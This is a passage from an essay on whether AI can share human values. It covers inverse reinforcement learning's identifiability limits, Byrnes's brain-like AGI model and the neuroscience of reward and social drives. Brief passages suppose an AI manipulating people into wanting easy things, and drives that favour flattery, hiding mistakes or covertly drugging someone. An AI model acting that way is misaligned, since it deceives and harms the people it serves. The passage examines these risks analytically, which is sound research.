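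A somewhat finer description would be more informative. In an animal, hunger makes food more rewarding, and the animal learns which places and actions lead to food. Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction formula describes this without mentioning cells, so engineers could build it into the robot. They could also make the robot's hunger compete with its other aims, so that it sometimes put off charging to finish helping someone. At this level, the robot might resemble a human more closely than an octopus does, despite having no neurons. The similarity ranking reverses at a still finer level, because when a human or an octopus runs short of energy, the shortage affects the same cells that control its response, whereas a robot's processor can work as well at 20% charge as at 90%.

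If the argument from multiple realizability succeeds, it removes only the objection that a machine cannot want anything because it isn't made of brain tissue. It provides no evidence that a particular AI wants anything, just as the possibility of building a clock out of wood is no evidence that a given wooden box tells the time. Someone would have to examine the AI and find states that play the right role.

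The argument also leaves open how closely the role must match. In 1988 Putnam gave up the functionalism he had founded, arguing that systems in different computational states could share a mental state, just as systems made of different materials could. If he was right, a machine might share a human desire without using a human algorithm. Cao's argument instead supports a match so detailed that it requires something close to biology.

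Bechtel and Mundale's remark about purpose suggests choosing between these extremes according to what the description is for. A family that only needs a care robot to bring meals on time can use the coarse description, which a well-programmed machine will satisfy. If they also need to know whether the robot would give up its own charging time during a power cut, they need a description that includes how its aims compete. If they hope that years of caring for someone will change what it wants, as it might change a person, the description must also include how the robot learns.

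## Can human values be read off from human behaviour?

People's choices are evidence of what they want, so a machine might be able to infer their values by observing enough choices, without anyone studying the brain. If it could, AI would need to match humans only at the computational level, and engineers could use whatever algorithm and hardware they found convenient.

That hope combines two claims, one for each reading of "computational level". The first is that a machine that reproduced the human input-output function would have everything that matters. The second is that we can work out the objective from the input-output function. Reinforcement learning researchers call an agent's input-output function its **policy**, the full rule for what it does in each situation.

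### Inferring rewards from choices

**Inverse reinforcement learning** searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the inverse method with a very similar one that economists developed independently. Both methods assume that people are rational, meaning that their choices maximise expected reward given their beliefs.

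A reward function has an advantage over imitating people's choices, because it can also be applied to situations nobody has recorded. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had varied too little to predict the effect of a cut from past data. Economists estimated what Danish buyers wanted from a car and computed how they would respond to taxes no government had tried. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

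Drivers usually know where they are going and take a sensible route, but people are less reliable elsewhere. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that assumed she was rational might infer that she likes losing sleep over deadlines she then misses. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI researchers for having largely assumed, without considering alternatives, that behaviour reveals values.

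### One record, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of two things. One is the reward function $R$. The other is a **planner** $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. To see why this is hard, suppose the woman who fetched a glass of water always has tea in the morning and water in the evening. The table gives three reward functions, with invented numbers.

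| Option | $R$ | $-R$ | Zero | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning: tea | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | ✓ |
| Morning: water | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | |
| Evening: tea | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Evening: water | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | ✓ |

She has tea in the morning and water in the evening if her reward function is $R$ and her planner picks the highest-scoring option. She does the same if her reward function is $-R$ and her planner picks the lowest-scoring option, or if nothing matters to her and her planner outputs "tea in the morning, water in the evening" whatever reward function it receives.

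A robot designed to help her would act differently under each of these three readings. Suppose her reward function really is $R$. Under the first reading, the robot would bring tea in the morning and water in the evening, for a total reward of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Under the second, it would bring water in the morning and tea in the evening, for a total of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, the lowest available. Under the third, it could bring her anything.

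Armstrong and Mindermann add another pair, in which every action she takes scores 1, every other action scores 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest score. A robot that accepted this pair would treat each of her mistakes as something she wanted, so if she usually knocked her cup over, it would help her do that.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The example generalises. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy meets the requirement. They also assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so observing more behaviour cannot help.

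The possible damage is large. A machine's **regret** is the reward it could have obtained for someone minus the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. If the worst possible regret is 100, no policy can guarantee a regret below 50.

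The robot could not settle the matter by asking her, because speech is behaviour too and her policy already includes her answers. A woman with reward function $-R$ and a planner that minimises reward would also say that she likes tea in the morning. We would rightly dismiss that reading as absurd, but nothing she said or did gives us grounds for dismissing it. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

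### Ned Block's lookup table

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that would work much like the woman with no preferences. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It could converse for an hour as well as its programmers, but Block denied that it had any intelligence of its own. The machine's planner outputs a stored policy without using a reward function.

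A similar table for a care robot would list the right action for every possible history of sensor readings. Since each entry covers a whole history, the table could include changes of mind, such as stricter views on long showers after a drought. The robot would then share human values in its behaviour, in all three senses set out at the start. Whether it wanted anything would depend on the theory of desire, but a patient who cared only about how it acted would have no reason to object.

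No one could build this table. Suppose the robot has just 20 yes-or-no sensors and reads them once a minute. An hour of readings can take $2^{1200}$ forms, or about $10^{361}$. A tester who had tried a billion of these every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{27}$.

A machine that matched humans on every possible input would be guaranteed to behave well, whatever it was like inside. But tests can cover only a tiny fraction of those inputs, and the machine's procedure determines what it does on the rest. GPT-4, for example, could count to 30 more reliably than to 29. Judging how a machine will behave on untested inputs therefore requires knowledge of its procedure.

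### Does a preference for simple explanations help?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function won't identify the right one, although scientists usually prefer the simplest of the endlessly many theories that fit their data. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying a planner to a reward function to get the policy takes very little code, so no pair that yields the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. But turning the policy into one of the absurd pairs, such as "follow this policy whatever the reward" with a reward of zero, also takes very little code. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule them out.

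This leaves open whether the *true* pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, mainly because it contains information about how biased a person is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias. They add that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational.

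These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If a brain produces choices by combining something like a reward function with something like a planner, a program that did the same might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The absurd pairs would then have to contain that program, plus a little extra. Physicists face a similar problem, since a law that just lists everything that happens could always "explain" the history of the universe, but they still rely on simplicity.

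The conjecture is therefore doubtful, but the problem of the reversed sign remains. A list of penalties can be as short as a list of rewards, and picking the smallest number takes no more code than picking the largest. Even if we found the right machinery by favouring simple explanations, we could still mistake everything the woman wants for things she wants to avoid.

### Perfectly rational people are ambiguous too

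Even if we knew that she was perfectly rational, many different reward functions would make her observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, reported this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't provide evidence about what the person wants.

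Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much remains undetermined, even with infinite data. One source of ambiguity is **potential shaping**. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each situation, and change the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ as follows, where $\gamma$ is the discount:

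$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best course of action stays the same. Suppose that walking to the kitchen earns the woman 0, drinking there earns her 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Let $\Phi$ be 10 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. Walking to the kitchen now earns 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, drinking earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and walking back without drinking earns −10. From her desk, the trip is worth 9 under both reward functions, because the original function's reward of 10 comes one step later and is discounted to 9. Every other plan also keeps its value. She therefore behaves the same way if she wants water as she would if she wanted to be in the kitchen and drank to avoid a penalty for leaving.

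Now someone installs a tap at her desk. Under $R$, she should drink there immediately. But if drinking at the desk also scores 0 under $R'$, a robot that had learned $R'$ would take her to the kitchen first.

Chance creates another ambiguity. If a vending machine gives tea half the time and coffee half the time, a patient who values tea at 4 and coffee at 6 expects 5 from pressing the button, and so does a patient who values them at −90 and 100. Both will press it equally often. If a new machine dispenses only tea, the first patient gets something quite pleasant and the second something dreadful. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the new environment works differently from the old one, the data may place essentially no limit on the learned reward. This result requires a reward function that can depend on the outcome as well as the action.

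Much of this ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, because the candidate reward functions lead to the same actions there. It therefore does little to stop a machine from sharing human values in the weakest sense, which is choosing as people do in familiar situations, but it matters when the machine has to choose in new ones. Watching the same person in many different environments can narrow down the candidates, but only if the observer already knows how the person plans.

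### Mistakes as evidence

A perfectly rational person's choices reveal which option she prefers but not by how much. If a person makes mistakes that follow a known rule, her choices can also reveal how strong her preference is. The usual model, **Boltzmann rationality**, makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its expected value. In the model's simplest setting, a woman who picks tea three times as often as water values tea about 1.1 units more, because the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1.

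*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a case in which a bias makes an agent's preferences easier to infer. A rational agent keeps away from a dangerous hole whatever rewards are near it, so its behaviour doesn't show which reward is larger. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about its optimism can tell which one that is. But the observer needs the right model of the bias, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as well known that the field's standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications.

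### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made these limits more precise without removing them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula for every reward function that would produce a given policy in an agent that mixes reward-seeking with some randomness. Without its time subscripts, the formula is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] + \nu(s)$$

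Here $\nu$ is the agent's value function, and the observer can choose almost any function for it. Each choice gives a different reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the same limit from finite sets of situations to much more general sets.

Choices reveal only how the options in a situation compare. If every option became better by the same amount, nobody would choose differently. Researchers often deal with this by adding a convention, such as fixing the reward of one action at zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this selects one of the many reward functions that fit. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that leads players to respond to each other in roughly the same way, without trying to recover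 the exact one.

People are also still discovering what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a film-goer who tries several genres before discovering that she prefers thrillers. An observer who knows only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero can learn which genre is best for her, but is not guaranteed to learn how much she likes the others. Under the stronger assumption that her choices follow the Boltzmann rule ever more closely, the observer can also learn how much she likes each genre relative to the others.

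More records of a person's behaviour don't necessarily reveal more about their values. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible people who have sent the same messages and reported the same feelings, but who differ in a preference about commitment that neither has yet expressed. A method that relies only on these records must be wrong about one of the two people at least half the time, however many records there are.

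*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from work on social preferences, that researchers can infer people's values in fine detail from their choices. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the method starts with a model of how people turn values into choices. Such a model may be good enough for simple economic games, but it is much less likely to be good enough for a patient who begs for water that her doctor has forbidden.

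### Where could the missing assumption come from?

People often agree about what others want. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that they can't infer this from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans share **normative assumptions**, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, people might assume that a man who swears when he misses a train wanted to catch it. A machine that interpreted people as people do would also have these assumptions, so it would match humans in part of their algorithm as well as in their choices.

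Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn people's biases from data. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around a grid with rewards and penalties on some squares. Some agents were rational, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or too confident or too cautious about risk. Half of the twelve kinds also acted with random noise. A neural network learned how the agents planned and used this to infer what they wanted. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward someone would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

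| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, with no rational starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the agents' biases helped, but only with an extra assumption, either that the agents were nearly rational or that the researchers already knew what the agents wanted in some tasks. The method in the last row learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour better than its rivals after the researchers moved the walls. For the rational agent, its predictions were 72% accurate, against 64% for the version that started from a rational planner.

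These were simulations of simple tasks, and the network was an imprecise planner. When the agent was rational, an exact planner recovered 98% of the possible reward and the network about 87%. Better networks should close that gap, but they would not supply the missing assumption.

Another approach is to change how people express their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could get people to do this in a way that fits the model a machine uses. This could make the data easier to interpret, as clear instructions on a form do. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine guided by people's behaviour might manipulate them into wanting things that are easy to provide, and then count them as satisfied.

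### Looking at the planner itself

The missing assumption could instead come from neuroscience. If researchers knew how a brain turns rewards into choices, they would know $p$ and could rule out most of the pairs. In the drinks example, evidence that the woman's brain compares predicted rewards and selects the higher one would rule out both the planner that minimises reward and the one that ignores it. This would determine how $R$ ranks tea and water, but not necessarily the numbers it assigns to them.

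Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win his money and be judging by the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests he has the stronger hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. Someone who could read her algorithm would see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or bad.

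Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that an observer could also learn a lot from how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. This requires assumptions about her rationality, but reading the algorithm requires assumptions too. In their example, the algorithm's steps have labels such as "probability of winning", but neurons don't come with such labels. A researcher who finds activity that rises before a choice must still decide whether it represents a predicted reward, a predicted cost or the effort of deciding. The activity's effects on learning can help the researcher decide, since a signal that strengthens whatever came before it behaves like reward. But treating that signal as a guide to what is good for the person is a normative assumption that an addict has reason to reject.

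A brain may also not divide neatly into planner and reward. The woman who walks to a broken tap out of habit is using a different procedure from the one she plans with, and the two may conflict. Her preferences may be a pattern that observers find in many interacting processes rather than a quantity stored anywhere. If so, even with a complete account of her algorithm, observers would still have to decide which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct. The innate reward function is a more promising target, because there is evidence that particular circuits produce it, and researchers can study those circuits without inferring everything from her choices.

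## Would copying the brain's reward system be enough?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, thinks that the brain's innate reward function explains why people ever care about one another, and that AI may need something like it. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can work things out and get things done as broadly as adult humans can. He calls an AGI brain-like if it uses learning and thinking algorithms similar to the brain's, whatever its goals. He expects people to build such systems but doesn't welcome them, and compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety.

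Byrnes places his safety work mostly at Marr's computational level, understood as the level of the objective. He asks what the brain's loss function is, and much less how the brain minimises it. He hopes neuroscientists will work out the cortex's detailed algorithm last, because knowing it would help people build AGI far more than it would help them make AGI safe. On this view, engineers who want a machine with human values should study the brain's drives and leave most of its learning machinery alone.

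### A learning system and a steering system

Byrnes divides the brain in two. The **Learning Subsystem** takes up more than 90% of its volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He holds that it learns from scratch, so its output is useless early in life, perhaps a random twitch, and improves with experience. The **Steering Subsystem**, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives and sends reward signals. A squirrel and a human have broadly similar learning systems, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social standing, among many other things.

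The Steering Subsystem also has its own simple senses. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead because a circuit in its brainstem detects the shape and triggers the running. The visual cortex couldn't do this from birth. It learns patterns from experience, so the genes can't specify in advance which of its cells will come to represent a bird.

In Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025), a desire, such as the desire for world peace or a nap, is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. We have been calling these desires learned goals. Byrnes argues that all of them, including the wish for justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate drives. His *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) supports this with the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and Atari games from reward. If its reward were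 always zero, MuZero would act at random forever and would never start fighting for justice.

### One learning rule, two reward functions

In the standard theory, an agent learns from its **reward prediction error**, the difference between how well things went and how well it expected them to go:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V$ and $\gamma$ are the value function and discount from before, $s$ is the situation the agent was in, $s'$ is the one that followed, and $r$ is the reward it received in between. The agent corrects its old estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error $\delta$, so $V(s)$ becomes $V(s) + \alpha\delta$.

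Suppose two identical care robots can either answer a patient's call or polish the floor. Each job ends the episode, so the error is the reward minus the robot's estimate for that job, $r - V$. Both robots start with estimates of zero and adjust the estimate by half the error after each job. The first robot's designers set a reward of 10 for answering a call and 2 for polishing, and the second robot's designers reversed these rewards.

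| Times each job was tried | Robot 1: answer | Robot 1: polish | Robot 2: answer | Robot 2: polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 8.75 |

After three tries, the first robot prefers the patient and the second prefers the floor. An engineer who inspected only their learning rule could not tell them apart. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes makes the same point about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. It gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and if its programmers swapped the two signs, the same program would become very good at losing.

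This shows that copying the learning algorithm isn't enough, but it leaves open whether copying the reward function would be enough, because both robots faced the same two jobs and could reliably tell which one they had done.

### Does dopamine carry a prediction error?

The best-known evidence that brains learn this way comes from monkeys. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the theory with recordings from single dopamine neurons in animals receiving drops of fruit juice. When the juice came without warning, the neurons fired a short burst. After the monkeys had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the neurons responded to the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

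The formula predicts all three results. If the juice is worth 10, the error is 10 − 0 = 10 for a surprising drop, 10 − 10 = 0 for an expected one, and 0 − 10 = −10 for a missing one.

In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues found that dopamine neurons don't all use the same expectation of reward. They analysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Some neurons switched from a dip in firing to a burst at small amounts, and others only at larger ones. If the brain kept a single estimate, they should all have switched at about the same amount. In a second task, smells told the mice that they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward, and the neurons again reflected different expectations. Together they carried information about the whole range of likely rewards, which the researchers could partly reconstruct from the recordings. A learner with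 this information can tell a certain reward of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10, but one that stores only averages can't, because both average 5. Two machines with the same reward function might therefore have different information to use when deciding how much risk to take with a patient.

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the entire prediction-error account in 2022. They proposed that animals learn by working out, after a reward, which earlier event probably caused it. To compare the two theories, they gave mice drops of sugar water at random times and measured the dopamine released in the striatum. Because nothing signalled the drops, a prediction-error account implied that the response should stay level or shrink as the mice got used to receiving sugar in that setting, but it grew. The researchers concluded that dopamine conveys causal associations and only sometimes resembles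 a prediction error.

Later experiments have supported both causal and prediction-error models. In 2024, Eric Garr and colleagues weakened the link between one cue and its reward in rats by also giving that reward without the cue. A causal model fitted the resulting dopamine signals better than a standard prediction-error model did. In 2025, Lechen Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials in which a smell predicted a reward. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to that smell, and it evoked less dopamine. When a second smell came before the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response to the first smell changed. Jeong's model couldn't explain the difference, but a prediction-error model could if it represented the time between trials in a suitable way.

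Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on which side is right. He uses "reinforcement learning" in the old psychological sense, in which animals tend to repeat whatever worked out well, and even a mouse that looks back from sugar to find its cause must first treat sugar as significant. The dispute matters more if sharing human values means, in the most demanding sense, forming and revising them as people do. A machine that looked for the causes of its rewards might draw different lessons from the same experiences than one that learned by correcting its predictions.

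### Where are the drives?

Dopamine recordings show that the brain has a teaching signal, but they don't show which circuits determine what counts as good. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) look for an answer in the types of cell in each brain region. Recent atlases sort the cells of the whole mouse brain by which genes are active in them. One of these, published by Zizhen Yao and colleagues in 2023, divides about four million cells into 5,322 clusters.

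The atlases show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex, which one of them had estimated might contain as many as 1,000 types. Different areas of cortex mostly contain the same types in slightly different proportions. Chen and Macosko argue that this is what we should expect from Byrnes's division. A general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of the same parts, but each innate drive or reflex does a particular job and needs its own parts.

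They thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems, so their agreement with him isn't independent support. The atlases are independent support, but we can't tell from the counts what the cells do. The brainstem also controls breathing and swallowing, and swallowing alone requires precise timing across dozens of muscles. Much of the variety could belong to reflexes like these and have little to do with reward.

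Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence. Experimenters have produced thirst, itch and nausea in rodents by activating particular groups of cells in these regions. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. This is good evidence that deep circuits can set off complicated feelings, but it doesn't show that everything people care about starts there.

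### Why Byrnes expects alien motives

If motives come from the reward function, a brain-like AGI will care about whatever its programmers put in that function. Byrnes sorts the options into three groups.

| Kind of drive | Examples | Would a brain-like AGI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for intelligence | Curiosity; perhaps a pull towards human speech | Yes, at least early in training |
| Merely human | Sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness; also hunger and fear of spiders | Only if someone works out how it operates and persuades developers to include it |
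| Invented by programmers | Increasing a bank balance; designing a better solar cell | Probably, because it is the obvious way to get a job done |

Curiosity is in the first group because a learner that knows nothing needs a reason to explore. Later, an AGI trying to improve a solar cell could seek new information simply because it has learned that this helps, so its programmers might be able to switch off its curiosity drive. Social drives are in the second group. Developers who take the easiest route will therefore include the first and third groups and leave out the second, which is why Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have "radically nonhuman motivations" by default.

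This prediction depends on developers' choices as well as on neuroscience. Today's language models are usually helpful, but Byrnes doesn't see this as evidence against his prediction, because they get most of their abilities by imitating human text and his argument is about agents that keep learning from reward. A sympathetic essay in Asterisk acknowledges that his argument is limited in this way. If developers can reach general intelligence by enlarging language models, they can learn much less about safety from his account of the brain.

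### Understanding ethics without caring about it

Byrnes argues that social drives aren't necessary for intelligence because some intelligent people seem to lack the usual ones. He says he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well. They understood science, language and other people, and they carried out elaborate plans. They could explain what honour or justice required, but it didn't move them. He also cites Jon Ronson's account of a programme that tried to teach psychopaths empathy, in which participants got better at faking it.

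Byrnes's acquaintances are weak evidence, but researchers have tested part of the claim. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prisoners to separate acts that are morally wrong from acts that only break a convention. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, though some narrower traits did. Byrnes's argument depends on psychopaths being able to recognise moral wrongs, and the study found no general inability to do so.

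If even one person understands ethics but is unmoved by it, understanding doesn't guarantee caring. A machine that answers every question about ethics correctly could still be indifferent to the patient who begs for water. Byrnes similarly argues that if someone is told they "ought" to do something and keeps asking why, the answers must eventually reach something they already find good or bad in itself.

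The example doesn't show that intelligence is possible without any social drives. Byrnes concedes that the sociopaths in it had some, since they were more interested in manipulating people than toys. They also grew up among people who talked to them, fed them and punished them. A mind with no interest in people might never learn enough from them to become as capable as the sociopaths were.

It is also unclear whether people with psychopathy lack a drive. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men films of hands touching affectionately, hurting or rejecting one another. When they simply watched, the offenders showed less activity than the other men in brain regions that respond to one's own touch and emotion. When the researchers asked them to feel with the people in the films, the difference shrank considerably. This suggests that the offenders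 have the capacity to empathize but that it doesn't engage by itself. Byrnes has a compatible hypothesis that sociopaths have low physiological arousal, which weakens the response of an otherwise normal circuit. If so, a copy of the reward system could include the circuit for compassion and still produce a callous AI because one setting was too low.

### Could a cortex be safe on its own?

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscientist, has a similar picture of the brain but draws the opposite conclusion about risk. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex builds a model of the world that has no goals or emotions of its own, and that these come from older parts of the brain. He concludes that engineers could copy the cortex, leave out the older parts, and have an intelligent machine with no desire to dominate anyone.

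Byrnes accepts most of this but replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. People want machines that get things done, so they will add some source of goals, and safety will then depend on that source, which Hawkins hardly discusses. Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins identifies "us" with the neocortex and hopes that we will overcome the primitive urges of the old brain. But if the neocortex has no goals, it can't hope to overcome anything. The wish to understand the universe must come from the Steering Subsystem, just as hunger does.

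Byrnes is right about the contradiction, but his first reply is less well supported. One of his readers suggested that developers could build something like a cortex and direct it with written instructions instead of drives. Today's language models are roughly like this, and they learned many of their habits by imitating people, without any reward. The MuZero example shows only that a pure reward learner needs a reward function, not that machines can't acquire motives in other ways. Shard theory and Beren Millidge's account of human values also give more weight to what a mind learns.

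### How can a circuit respond to a thought it can't read?

Engineers who agree with Byrnes and want to copy the drive behind compassion would face what he calls the **symbol grounding problem**, which is how an innate circuit comes to respond to the right learned patterns of brain activity. The brain must already have solved this problem. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives an example in which an acquaintance named Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid, and it stings. His brain represents Rita, politics and the insult as unlabeled patterns of activity that it learned during his lifetime. The circuit that makes insults hurt is innate, and the genes could not have specified which learned pattern would one day stand for Rita's remark.

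Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker hold that the cortex has specialised innate structure. If that structure included a detector for insults or cheating, genes could connect it directly to a drive, and there might be no problem to solve.

Byrnes's solution starts with a simpler case, a fear of spiders. An innate detector in the brainstem makes a person jump at small, skittering things. A **short-term predictor**, probably in the striatum or amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and learns which of them come just before the jump. It soon responds to the word "spider", to a web, or to the corner of the basement where the last spider was. A fixed connection carries the predictor's output back to the brainstem, which can respond to it without interpreting the cortical patterns.

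The predictor has to feed into the reward. If only the sight of a large spider produced a negative reward, a person who saw one would learn to solve the problem by closing her eyes. When the predictor also contributes to the reward, the thought that a spider is nearby stays unpleasant even with her eyes closed, and she keeps wanting it gone. Similarly, a person can feel a burst of pleasure when she realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

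Songbirds provide evidence that brains can compute rewards from something they have learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk, some of its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the memorised version, or further from it. The young bird's genes can't contain the older bird's song, so it must be scoring itself against what it has learned. These error signals weaken when it sings to a potential mate.

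### Sympathy and approval

Feelings about other people require additional mechanisms. Byrnes set out a proposal in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and still presents it as a sketch in the May 2026 version. Suppose a nurse enters a room and sees a patient wince.

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and movement switch on a signal in her Steering Subsystem that marks the presence of another person.
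2. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws her attention away from the sensations of her own body. The parts of her cortex that represent feelings normally follow those sensations. Now they settle on the feeling she associates with the patient, which is pain.
3. A predictor has learned from her own past that this pattern goes with displeasure, so it sends a "displeasure" signal to the Steering Subsystem.
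4. Because the other-person signal is on, innate circuitry can treat the displeasure as the patient's.

What happens next depends on whether her brain classes the patient as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake, which her level of arousal tracks. Roughly,

$$\text{reward} \approx \text{arousal} \times \text{friendliness} \times \text{the other person's apparent pleasure}$$

In an example with invented numbers, the patient's apparent pleasure is −6 and the nurse's arousal is 0.5. If he counts as a friend (friendliness +1), her reward is −3 and she wants his pain to stop. If he counts as an enemy (friendliness −1), her reward is +3 and she enjoys his pain.

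When the other person is thinking about her, as people usually are when they make eye contact, the same circuit would instead make her react to how he feels about her. That gives four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | **Sympathy Reward**: I want them to be happy | **Approval Reward**: I want them to think well of me |
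| Enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward**: I want them to suffer | **Provocation Reward**: I want to pick a fight |

Byrnes traces a large part of morality to the rewards in the top row. Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant to know that a friend is in pain, even if the friend is far away. Approval Reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. People can also get a little Approval Reward by imagining how they would look to others. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day. Imagined approval could explain why someone feels proud of keeping a promise nobody else knows about.

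An exact copy of the human drives would also reproduce the bad side effects of both rewards. The nurse can escape her discomfort by relieving the patient's pain, but also by looking away, deciding that he is exaggerating, or coming to see him as an enemy. Sympathy Reward would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. Approval Reward encourages flattery and the hiding of mistakes.

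Engineers might try to leave out spite by fixing friendliness at a positive value. Byrnes considers this, but he thinks a machine that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. On his account, people recognise a feeling in others using predictors that learned from their own experience of it. He suspects that the machine might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. If so, the advice from Mineault and colleagues to copy only the beneficial traits will be harder to follow than it sounds.

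### How well supported is the sketch?

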